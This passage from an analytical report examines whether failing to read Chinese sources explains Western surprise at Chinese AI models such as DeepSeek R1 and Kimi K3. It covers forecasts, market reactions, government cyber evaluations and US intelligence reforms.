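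Tsai's figure of two years was longer than any of the measured gaps. Recorded Future found that the best Chinese model on Arena had trailed the best American one by three to six months since January 2024. In May 2024, a month after the podcast, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had in February. Arena tends to make gaps look small, but even the longest lag in Epoch's series since 2023 is 14 months. Tsai may have had more than models in mind, since he was talking about AI development in general.

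His estimate influenced others, including Shao (2024), who agreed in *A trip to Shanghai’s AI mega-conference*, a July commentary for Fortune, that China was at least two years behind. Shao, who advises technology companies, found mostly imitations of ChatGPT at the exhibition. One program drew a baby with bright fuchsia skin. Most of the chatbots needed prompts in English, so she suspected many ran on foreign models. She expected the United States to keep its lead, but added that Chinese companies had often started behind and caught up.

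One of her main arguments, that Chinese developers had to train on the smaller, censored Chinese internet, was wrong. According to Recorded Future, they also train on English text and use some of the same web collections as American developers. Shao named four start-ups as leaders and left out DeepSeek, which had set off a price war two months earlier. Visiting Shanghai did not help her find it, perhaps because companies choose what to exhibit at a trade fair.

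### Schmidt's reversal

Eric Schmidt is a software executive by background, not a China specialist. *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* (Martinez, 2023) covered his October 2023 talk at Harvard's Institute of Politics. He returned in November 2024 and said the United States was falling behind China. The Harvard Crimson pointed out that this reversed his earlier position that America was leading.

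This was at least Schmidt's second change of tone. He had led a commission that advised Congress on AI and national security, and after it reported, he said on the Hoover Institution podcast *The Pacific Century* that China was "organized to win" and that America was not ready for the competition. The commission had a staff and plenty of money, so he may have had help from people who read Chinese, even if he doesn't read it himself.

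In 2024 Schmidt attributed his reversal mostly to a failed assumption about chips. He and other experts had known that they could not contain software, but had thought they could limit China's hardware, and "it worked for a while". He said China now seemed to have gathered enough chips, and also mentioned its subsidies and plentiful electricity.

Schmidt was wrong about who was ahead, since the best public models in November 2024 were American. But the gap was narrowing, as he suggested, and someone who believed him would have been less shocked by R1 two months later than someone who believed Tsai.

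### Eight months or three to six

Two American estimates from the spring of 2025 relied on test results. Fist told Congress in April that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted from the month Anthropic reportedly finished training it, which makes the gap longer than counting from its release. He also compared ordinary chatbot models, although DeepSeek's R1 was closer to its American counterpart.

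In May, Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months, based mainly on Arena scores. Its analysts cite many Chinese documents on subjects such as policy, talent and chips, but they didn't need these to estimate the lag because Arena publishes its scores in English. They also say R1 cut the gap to under three months by matching o1, which is inconsistent with their own date for o1 of September 2024, four months before R1.

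Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) gave an even smaller figure, reporting that the American lead on the company's index of seven tests had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. All three estimates, made within the same few months, relied on English-language test results, so they differ because of the choice of tests and dates.

### The 20% at AGI-Next

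On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chances at less than 20%.

The transcript doesn't support this. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), only Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a number. He said 20% and called that "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high". The other two panelists who answered gave neither a number nor a clear verdict. eWeek changed Lin's figure to "less than 20%" and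 attributed it to the group, although the article did report Yao's optimism further down.

ChinaTalk had worked from a transcript posted by a Chinese technology account and cut it by half, and anyone who reads English could check the number against its version. The distortion came from loose reporting. A translator could have prevented it, but so could an editor with the English transcript.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. He said OpenAI and others devoted a huge share of theirs to research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. Yao cited China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines and its weak market for business software, but he was most concerned about a shortage of people willing to take risks. He said Chinese teams could usually reproduce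 a method within months once someone had proved that it worked.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had warned in his talk that the gap might be widening. He said China was releasing its models openly and feeling good about it, while most American models were closed. Tang could not measure unreleased American models any better than an outsider could. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) included a similar warning in its computer-generated summary.

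### Readers and non-readers compared

The estimates cover different things. Some are backward-looking estimates of the gap, some identify only who is ahead, and those from AGI-Next concern a possible change of leader years later. The last column uses the measurement closest to each estimate in time and meaning.

| Date | Speaker | Access to Chinese sources | Estimate | Which gap | Measured value |
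|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao | Papers, interviews, forums | "Not far behind" | Backward-looking, models of 2020–2022 | No comparable index |
| June 2023 | Ding | Same | 1.5 to 2 years | Backward-looking, GPT-3 only | 16 to 19 months to match its training computing |
| October 2023 | Schmidt | No Chinese known; advisers possible | US leading | Who is ahead | US ahead |
| April 2024 | Tsai | Company insider | 2 years | Unspecified | 3 to 6 months on Arena; at most 14 on the ECI |
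| July 2024 | Shao | On the spot in Shanghai | At least 2 years | Unspecified | Same |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | No Chinese known; advisers possible | US falling behind | Who is ahead | US ahead, by 3 to 6 months on Arena |
| April 2025 | Fist | Mainly English and translations | About 8 months | Backward-looking, from end of training | Under 3 months on Artificial Analysis' index |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Many Chinese documents | 3 to 6 months | Backward-looking, Arena | Same |
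| January 2026 | Lin | Company insider | 20% | Chinese company leading in 3 to 5 years | Unknown until 2029–2031 |
| January 2026 | Yao | Company insider | "Quite high" | Same | Unknown until 2029–2031 |
| January 2026 | Tang | Company insider | Possibly widening | Includes unreleased models | About 4 months between open and closed public models |

The language explanation fits these estimates poorly. In 2024, the people closest to Chinese AI made the largest errors about the size of the lag, and they overestimated it, which would have made R1 more surprising. Tsai's estimate of two years was four to eight times the Arena figure. OpenAI's estimate of four to six months proved about right, but it was not about China. The insiders at AGI-Next had much the same access as one another but disagreed about whether a Chinese lead was likely.

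Chinese sources seem to have been most useful when outsiders could test few Chinese models. Ding and Xiao found only four publicly accessible Chinese models in January 2023, so people who read Chinese announcements and papers had an advantage in judging models like Wu Dao 2.0. By 2024, anyone could look at Arena or download the models. Reading Chinese sources still helped, but it mattered less for judging how far behind China was.

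This sample can show that access to Chinese sources is not enough to get the lag right, since that takes only one clear counterexample, but it can't show how much access helps on average. It consists of 11 statements from people whose views attracted attention, and some aren't independent, since Shao was agreeing with Tsai. If readers of Chinese were right 70% of the time and other people 50%, a fair test would need about 90 independent judgments from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

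The groups differ in more than language. Tsai runs a company, Ding is a political scientist and Fist works on technology policy. The table has no pair of experts with the same technical training who differ only in their ability to read Chinese.

### Reasons to understate and overstate

A Chinese executive has reasons to make the gap sound large. Doing so helps the case against chip restrictions, avoids provoking new ones, and supports requests for government money. At the end of the AGI-Next panel, the moderator called for more capital and computing for China's AI industry. Tsai also complained about chips when he estimated that China was two years behind.

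Executives also want to impress investors and recruits, which makes some of their pessimism more credible. Tang said that the gap might be widening soon after Zhipu had gone public, when the remark was unlikely to please new shareholders. Lin answered the moderator's question with a low number, even though he called the question "dangerous" because speakers at such an event are not supposed to be discouraging.

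Americans can benefit from raising alarm about China's progress, but motives alone don't tell us which way to correct an estimate. Schmidt praised Chinese subsidies as something that "we in America don't do", and America would have more reason to start them if it were falling behind. Fist was asking Congress for a new technical team, although his estimate of an eight-month lag was calmer than much of what people were saying about DeepSeek at the time. Recorded Future sells warnings about threats, yet it predicted that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

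### Forecasts with a score

Forecasting sites offer better evidence because they record the question and the probability before the outcome is known. The table covers four forecasts about Chinese models. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.

The first question is *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus. The second is Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), the third is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), and the last is Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score* (2025).

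| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI lab in China before 2026 | May 2023 | 136 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 | 0.03 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | January 2024 | 37 | 81% | Yes, February 2024 | 0.04 |
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year | October 2024 | 88 | 30% | Yes, January 2025 | 0.49 |
| Chinese model above all of OpenAI's on Arena at the end of March 2025 | March 2025 | 32 | 26% | No | 0.07 |

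The two early successes are less impressive than they look, because Metaculus must have used a looser definition of "frontier" than Epoch's. It resolved both as yes in the first half of 2024, when every frontier model by Epoch's definition was American.

The RAND question is the most useful because R1 settled it. DeepSeek's model reached third place on 23 January 2025, three days after its release and before the sell-off. The question's respondents had better records than the site's average forecaster, yet they gave a Chinese model only a 30% chance of ranking that high within the year. If they had held that view from the start and thought every month equally likely, they would have put the chance of it happening by 23 January at about 10%. R1 therefore surprised careful forecasters, but not extremely, since events with a 10% chance happen fairly often.

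The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions, but it does not attach probabilities to them. In 2024 it predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit because of R1. The prediction came only months before R1's release and was right about the kind of model, but it did not name a country.

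One 2025 prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* specified that a "narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The graders later counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's web development leaderboard, which looks like such a win. By their own standard, it should have been a partial success at most. Regrading it would barely change the overall record of 57%, which the State of AI Report (2026) calculates from 69 predictions, with half credit for partial successes.

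None of these published results separate the forecasters who read Chinese from those who don't. The RAND site opened the relevant question more than three months before R1's release, and 88 people had answered it by the time it closed. Asking them which languages they read would have taken little effort.

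## The second surprise: Kimi K3 in July 2026

After R1, the English-language press covered Chinese laboratories heavily, the American and British governments tested their models, and AI tools made translation cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still surprised many people in the West. That makes July 2026 a rough natural experiment, in which a suspected cause changed without anyone arranging it. If people missed R1 mainly because too little Chinese material reached them, the next strong Chinese model should have surprised them less. The experiment is rough because much else changed in the 18 months between the two releases, including what investors knew about AI.

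### What Moonshot released

Moonshot announced K3 on Thursday 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, perhaps the strongest model then on public sale (Gordon 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

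Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), is more modest than much of the coverage. The company wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience". The reported results fit that description. On eight coding tests, K3 beat Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 every time, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Fable 5 three times. On HLE, a very hard academic exam, it scored 43.5%, behind both Fable 5 (53.3%) and Opus 4.8 (49.8%).

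Even these scores may overstate K3's relative performance a little. Moonshot wrote one of the eight coding tests itself. It also tested Fable 5 "with fallback", meaning the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer requests that Fable 5 refused.

Gordon made K3 sound stronger, writing that according to Moonshot it had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot used those words about a single test, in which models rewrote code to make chips run faster. Gordon also cited an Arena result that put K3 ahead of every other model. This was apparently Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a program that users see. Developers preferred K3 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in that ranking (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). On the broader index from Artificial Analysis, K3 came third in July, behind the two American models Moonshot had named (ABC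 News' *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

### What Amodei, Musk and officials had forecast

Gordon wrote that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months. Amodei's own statement was narrower. On 5 May, on stage in New York, he discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found almost 300 security flaws in the Firefox browser. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei guessed other AI laboratories were one to three months behind and Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind". Companies therefore had roughly that long to repair the flaws.

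Amodei was estimating only how soon a Chinese model could find flaws as Mythos did. K3 arrived ten weeks later, but British and American testers soon found it far behind the leading American models at hacking, so his forecast was still unresolved in July. It became a well-known example of a failed forecast because reporters applied it to AI in general.

Elon Musk's forecast was broader. On 18 June someone asked on X when Chinese models would reach the level of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier. Musk answered "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, replied in English that it "won't take that long" (Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*, 2026). Tang had warned in January that the gap might be widening, so either he had changed his mind or he was promoting his company. K3 came out four weeks after Musk's answer. It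 matched Fable 5 in front-end coding but not overall, so Musk's forecast was clearly too late for front-end coding but had not yet been proven wrong about overall performance.

American officials and the people who write about them gave different estimates of the American lead, most commonly six to 12 months. Nickel and Miller's June article in Politico, *‘It’s a hurricane warning’* (2026), gave the United States "at most" that long before China could compete with models like Mythos. CAISI's May estimate of eight months fell within that range. But on 14 April the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had put the lead at three to six months, as The Edge Singapore reported. If he meant the time China needed to catch up, his range began on 14 July, two days before the launch. Anyone in Washington who relied on his estimate had little reason to be surprised.

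### Signs before the launch

Moonshot had been releasing strong models every few months. In January 2026 it said that Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks (SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters*, 2026). In April it made the same claim for K2.6 against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026). Developers choose which scores to publish, so readers were right to discount these claims, but K2.6 was only five months behind on Epoch AI's index.

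American customers provided better evidence. According to Gordon, the company behind Cursor, a popular American coding tool, acknowledged in March that its Composer 2 agent ran on K2.5. A company that builds its main product on a model has tested it more seriously than most reviewers. Musk was unusually well placed to know this, because his company SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion that summer (Fortune, 2026).

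Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was another sign. By Z.ai's own tests, it was close to Opus 4.8. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article pointed to a ranking of coding models by user preference in which GLM-5.2 was already above Fable 5. If the commenter was right, a Chinese model had passed Fable 5 in coders' preferences weeks before K3 did.

Those signs concerned earlier models. Three reports described K3 itself:

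- In December 2025 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported on an internal letter from Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. TechNode (2025) summarised it in English by 31 December, writing that Yang would spend new capital on chips to train K3 and aimed to match the global frontier in 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* also covered the letter, without the part about the frontier.
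- An undated English blog post, AI Explorer's *Kimi K3 Arrives Q3 with 2.5 Trillion Parameters*, got the quarter right and the size about 11% too low. It didn't predict how good K3 would be.
- Days before the launch, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that K3 would have two to three trillion parameters and beat Opus 4.8 on mainstream benchmarks. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot to launch model challenging Anthropic’s lead* reproduces the opening. PYMNTS's *China’s Moonshot Challenges Anthropic With a Bigger, Cheaper Model* adds that K3 was expected to trail Fable 5 and to challenge the assumption of an eight-to-12-month lag.

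The Financial Times report was right on every point that Moonshot's launch post covers. Yang's letter came much earlier but is weaker evidence, because many laboratories aim to reach the frontier and most don't.

Chinese-language reports that were equally exact about K3's level are hard to find. The nearest is a Shanghai Securities News item of 18 June, which PulseAugur's *Elon Musk's Fable 5 timeline for Chinese AI challenged by Z.ai CEO* reproduces in Chinese. It doesn't mention K3, but it cites people in the industry who thought that Musk's estimate was rather conservative and that the gap between Chinese and American models might be under seven months. Seven months after Fable 5's release is 10 January 2027, which is within the quarter Musk predicted, so an analyst who read the item in Chinese and believed it would barely have changed the forecast.

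The language explanation predicts telling evidence in Chinese and little in English. K3 showed the reverse, with the most telling report in a British newspaper, the Financial Times. This is not conclusive, because a better forecast may have circulated in private chats or on a Chinese platform that search engines cover badly. The Financial Times may also have needed a Chinese-speaking reporter to find its two sources. But one such reporter was enough to inform every English reader, so a general shortage of Chinese readers can't explain why the launch surprised people who follow AI.

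A better objection is that a few days' notice is too short to be useful. That's true for a government planning export controls, but short notice matters less to investors, who can sell in seconds. Their reaction to K3 is also easy to compare with their reaction to R1.

### Why Nvidia fell 2% and not 17%

On Friday 17 July, the first full trading day after the launch, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, the Japanese investment company SoftBank 9% and Z.ai almost 30%, according to Gordon. Investors often treat SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI, which was not publicly traded. Nvidia was down 1.2% in the early afternoon, Gordon reported, and closed 2.21% lower (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market*, 2026).

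| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Main market reaction | 27 January, a week later | 17 July, the next day |
| Nvidia that day | −17.0% | −2.2% |
| S&P 500 that day | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Nvidia relative to the S&P 500 | −15.5 points | −1.2 points |
| Output price compared with a leading American rival | About one twenty-seventh | About one third |

Nvidia's stock fell about an eighth as much as it did in January 2025. After subtracting the S&P 500's move, a crude way to estimate the abnormal return in an event study, the fall was about a thirteenth as large.

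Even that small remainder may have had little to do with K3, because chip shares had been falling for a month. The main index of American semiconductor shares lost 4.29% on 16 July, closing more than 22% below its June peak, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026) ("Wall Street's faith in AI faces a severe test"). The site blamed doubts about whether companies could keep spending so much on AI, after TSMC raised its investment plan for the year from at most $56 billion to at least $60 billion. It also blamed a delay to Google's next Gemini model. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) gave the same reason for Alphabet's fall that day. Neither account mentions K3 as a cause.

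Xinhua's report on Friday's trading makes K3 look more important than it was. Xinhua reported that the chip index had entered a bear market, a fall of at least 20%, and mentioned K3 in the next sentence. But the index had already entered a bear market a day earlier, according to 金融界's figures. On Friday an American market strategist gave a more ordinary explanation, that the market had "chip fatigue" (CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week*, 2026).

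The falls in Asia are also hard to attribute. Markets in Taipei and Tokyo had closed on Thursday before New York opened, so their losses on Friday were partly a delayed response to the American slide. TSMC's American-listed shares had already dropped 2.3% on Thursday.

Z.ai's loss was the largest reported, and it is easier to interpret because Z.ai makes no chips and sells models that compete directly with Moonshot's. Its investors also had some of the best access to Chinese information, since it trades in Hong Kong, where many investors read Chinese and had strong reason to follow Moonshot. Other news may have contributed to the fall, and a share that can lose 30% in a day is volatile to begin with. Still, if Chinese sources had revealed how capable K3 was before the launch, much of the fall should have come earlier.

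The smaller fall in Nvidia doesn't prove that investors had become better at following China. K3's price was a milder shock than R1's, and Nvidia's revenue had nearly doubled since investors last feared that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for chips. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts again expected demand for computing to rise after K3. They may have learned more about the economics of chips than about Chinese laboratories. The speed of the reaction is better evidence of improved attention, since investors took a week to notice R1 and about a day to react to K3.

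### K3 as a hacker

One week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but much worse than the leading American models. Most figures below come from that assessment, but the American score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into a working attack.

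| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 for the two best |

The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results are preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few exercises. But the gap is too large for those limits to explain. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and still fell 44 points short.

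The tests don't contradict Arena's ranking. A company that wanted a cheap model for building websites could reasonably conclude that the American lead had gone, but a security official had no reason to abandon an estimate that the lead was six to 12 months.

### The accusation of distillation

Earlier in 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models for industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate in general but objects when competitors use it to get another laboratory's capabilities quickly and cheaply, as Fortune explained.

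After K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a more specific accusation. According to The Decoder, he said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under export controls. Moonshot does not appear to have answered him publicly. In its launch post, published before the accusation, Moonshot attributes K3's strength to a new design and better training methods and data. It estimates that these changes let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as K2 did. The post mentions Nvidia's H200 and a chip from an unnamed second vendor, but only as hardware for a coding test, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about GB300s.

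The Decoder argues that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming and little about attacks. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't point to Fable 5, because DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same weakness in April, before Fable 5 existed. Chinese laboratories may all have distilled earlier Claude models, or they may all have focused on the benchmarks that customers look at, as Clark suspected of Moonshot.

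The dates also weaken the accusation about Fable 5. The model went on sale on 10 June. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access, and Anthropic then withdrew the model worldwide. K3 appeared 36 days after Fable 5's first release. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to polish K3 in the last weeks, including after Anthropic restored access, but it could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them in that time. Yang had been raising money to train K3 since December. The dates don't weaken the broader accusation, because earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

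If Anthropic is right about millions of exchanges, its usage records were among the best early evidence of what Moonshot was trying to teach its models. An American company held these records, and using them as a warning would have required security staff more than translators.

### How far the first reaction overshot

Axios wrote after the launch that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In the South China Morning Post, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, surprising many in Washington. Alibaba owns the newspaper and is an investor in Moonshot, and Chow based the claim partly on a new Alibaba model.

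Calling the gap "weeks" is right only on a generous reading. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, but that measures the gap only if the two were equally good, and Moonshot itself said they weren't. K3 consistently beat Opus 4.8, released in May, at coding, which suggests a lag of about two months in that skill. On Epoch's broader index, scaling01 put K3 about five months behind.

By 15 September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new American models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, according to ABC News. However, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, and one company can fill several places. The new releases also didn't change K3's backward-looking gap. Chinese laboratories kept releasing models too, including GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Mozilla put the best open models about four months behind closed ones.

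Axios therefore overstated the case, and could have known it at the time. Moonshot had said on launch day that K3 trailed two American models, and Axios' own article mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of the lead. People who had expected nothing comparable until winter were also wrong about coding, by perhaps six months. Nvidia's shareholders hardly overreacted. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." That was a fair assessment for the week after the launch, before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model.

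## How governments, laboratories and investors follow Chinese AI

NIST published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models about eight months after R1's release. American and British testers published their evaluations of K3 within a week of its release. The US government has become much faster at evaluating Chinese models, but testers can start only once a model is out. Someone else has to find the earlier signs and persuade busy officials or investors to take them seriously.

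### The CIA's translators

According to CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service dates from 1941, and US intelligence agencies long relied on open-source work largely for translations of the foreign press. The service's successor is the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines open-source intelligence as intelligence that comes entirely from public or commercially available information. The term is unrelated to downloadable AI models.

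Merchant (2023), in *Congress to the intel community*, reported that machine translation had largely replaced the people who transcribed tapes of foreign broadcasts. Ewbank (2024) wrote in an October paper for the Aspen Institute that the CIA used AI to sort, transcribe and translate material. The Open Source Enterprise also had a platform, OSIRIS, that used a language model to summarise huge amounts of public information. So the CIA was already using AI to translate material when R1 came out in January 2025, but if Amy Zegart's recollection is right, R1 still surprised it.

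The agencies had other problems with public sources that hiring translators would not have solved. Three people familiar with the Open Source Enterprise told Merchant that it had cut its budget several years in a row before 2022. Officers on classified networks often could not easily get on the ordinary internet. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the CIA needed some cultural change because people there preferred the excitement of stealing secrets to reading social media.

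Journalists, fund managers and other readers outside the government have also lost access to translations that now stay inside the CIA. The center that became the Open Source Enterprise in 2015 used to publish some of its translations, as the broadcast service had done for decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*.

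Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, ordered several reviews of this work and expected to settle their recommendations in 2023. Some people involved suggested that the Open Source Enterprise should no longer lead it. In March 2024, her office and the CIA published the *IC OSINT Strategy*, but the public version had only six pages and few details, as The Record reported in *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details*. Its four aims are to share data, coordinate collection, innovate, and develop the workforce and its methods. Language training could fall under the last of these but is not a separate aim.

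### What Washington knew in 2024

Pentagon employees reportedly found and used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024 without needing to know Chinese. But someone who tries a chatbot is not assessing a foreign competitor, and may have no reason to tell an intelligence analyst about it. The Cipher Brief infers from senior officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. If so, the agencies had found DeepSeek but either misjudged its technical work or paid it too little attention.

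Public surprise is weak evidence of a monitoring gap because the public cannot see the classified record. Analysts may have missed DeepSeek, or they may have written a warning that nobody read, or one that officials read and did not believe. The public would see much the same thing in each case. After the sell-off, the White House said that the National Security Council was reviewing what DeepSeek meant for national security, as The Cipher Brief reported in a separate article. The review is also weak evidence, since any White House would probably order one after such a crash, whatever the agencies had written beforehand.

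Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020, when the coronavirus was starting to spread. They found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, Merchant reported. A similar review of reports from the last months of 2024 could show whether anyone warned about DeepSeek, but no such review seems to be public.

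Carmen Medina, a retired CIA deputy director of intelligence, has suggested an experiment that would produce better evidence. A small group using only open sources would compete for several years with analysts who have top-secret clearances. If only some of the group's members read Chinese, comparing their forecasts with the other members' would also test the language explanation.

### What happened to the proposed reforms

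The Cipher Brief's commentary on DeepSeek argues that intelligence agencies still focus mostly on traditional threats and should give more attention to foreign technology and economics. It recommends a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, regular assessments of emerging technologies, and easier contact with companies. It says analysts must now go through onerous procedures before contacting people in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. Its recommendations don't mention translators or Chinese-language skills.

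SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, had proposed such a center before the DeepSeek shock, along with a separate organisation for open-source intelligence. R1 gave people who already wanted these reforms a new argument for them, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their diagnosis of a monitoring gap.

A different article in The Cipher Brief does address language, calling for an Open Source Center loosely modelled on the old broadcast service, which provided translations for the whole government during the Cold War.

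| Proposal | Step it would help | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A center for technology and economic intelligence | Attention | Congress repealed the intelligence director's authority to create new national centers |
| Regular assessments of foreign technology | Technical interpretation | Congress ordered one on Chinese biotechnology and related fields |
| Easier contact with companies | Technical interpretation | Congress abolished one office for it; the Senate is considering new programs |
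| A technical team for foreign models | Technical interpretation | CAISI tests released models |
| Better management of open-source work | Finding | Dropped from the 2025 law; the House is trying again |
| Translation for the whole government | Translating | No sign of adoption |

Most of these decisions are in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025. The act gave the intelligence director 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to appoint one manager for all intelligence collection on China. That deadline fell a month before K3. The act also ordered a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies with other departments, including those that run export controls. Both measures could help a warning reach the right person.

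The same act closed the Office of Engagement, which by law coordinated the agencies' contacts with companies, universities and think tanks. In August 2024, Haines had said that private companies had talent and knowledge in key fields that the government lacked (Defense One, *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector*, 2024). Individual agencies can still talk to companies, but closing the office went against almost every diagnosis of the DeepSeek surprise.

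The House wanted major reforms to open-source intelligence in the 2025 law, but they were dropped in negotiations. In July 2026 its Intelligence Committee proposed several of them again, including a count of the people each agency assigns to the work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Some of the reforms may have remained in effect in the meantime, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* directs agencies to follow the directions in both chambers' committee reports, and some of the relevant text is classified.

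Support for language training has, if anything, weakened in Congress. The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would repeal the law behind the intelligence agencies' Foreign Languages Program, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and agencies could go on teaching Chinese without the program. But the report came out on 5 August, less than three weeks after K3's launch, which suggests that the senators behind the bill did not blame the surprise at K3 on a shortage of linguists.

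CAISI is the clearest success. In April 2025, Fist suggested that NIST's AI Safety Institute could house the technical team he wanted. Two months later, the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI and tasked it with assessing foreign AI systems. When Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed Moonshot's K3 in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* at the end of July 2026, he could compare the company's claims with a government assessment. However, CAISI's published evaluations cover only released models, and Fist also wanted forecasts of unreleased ones.

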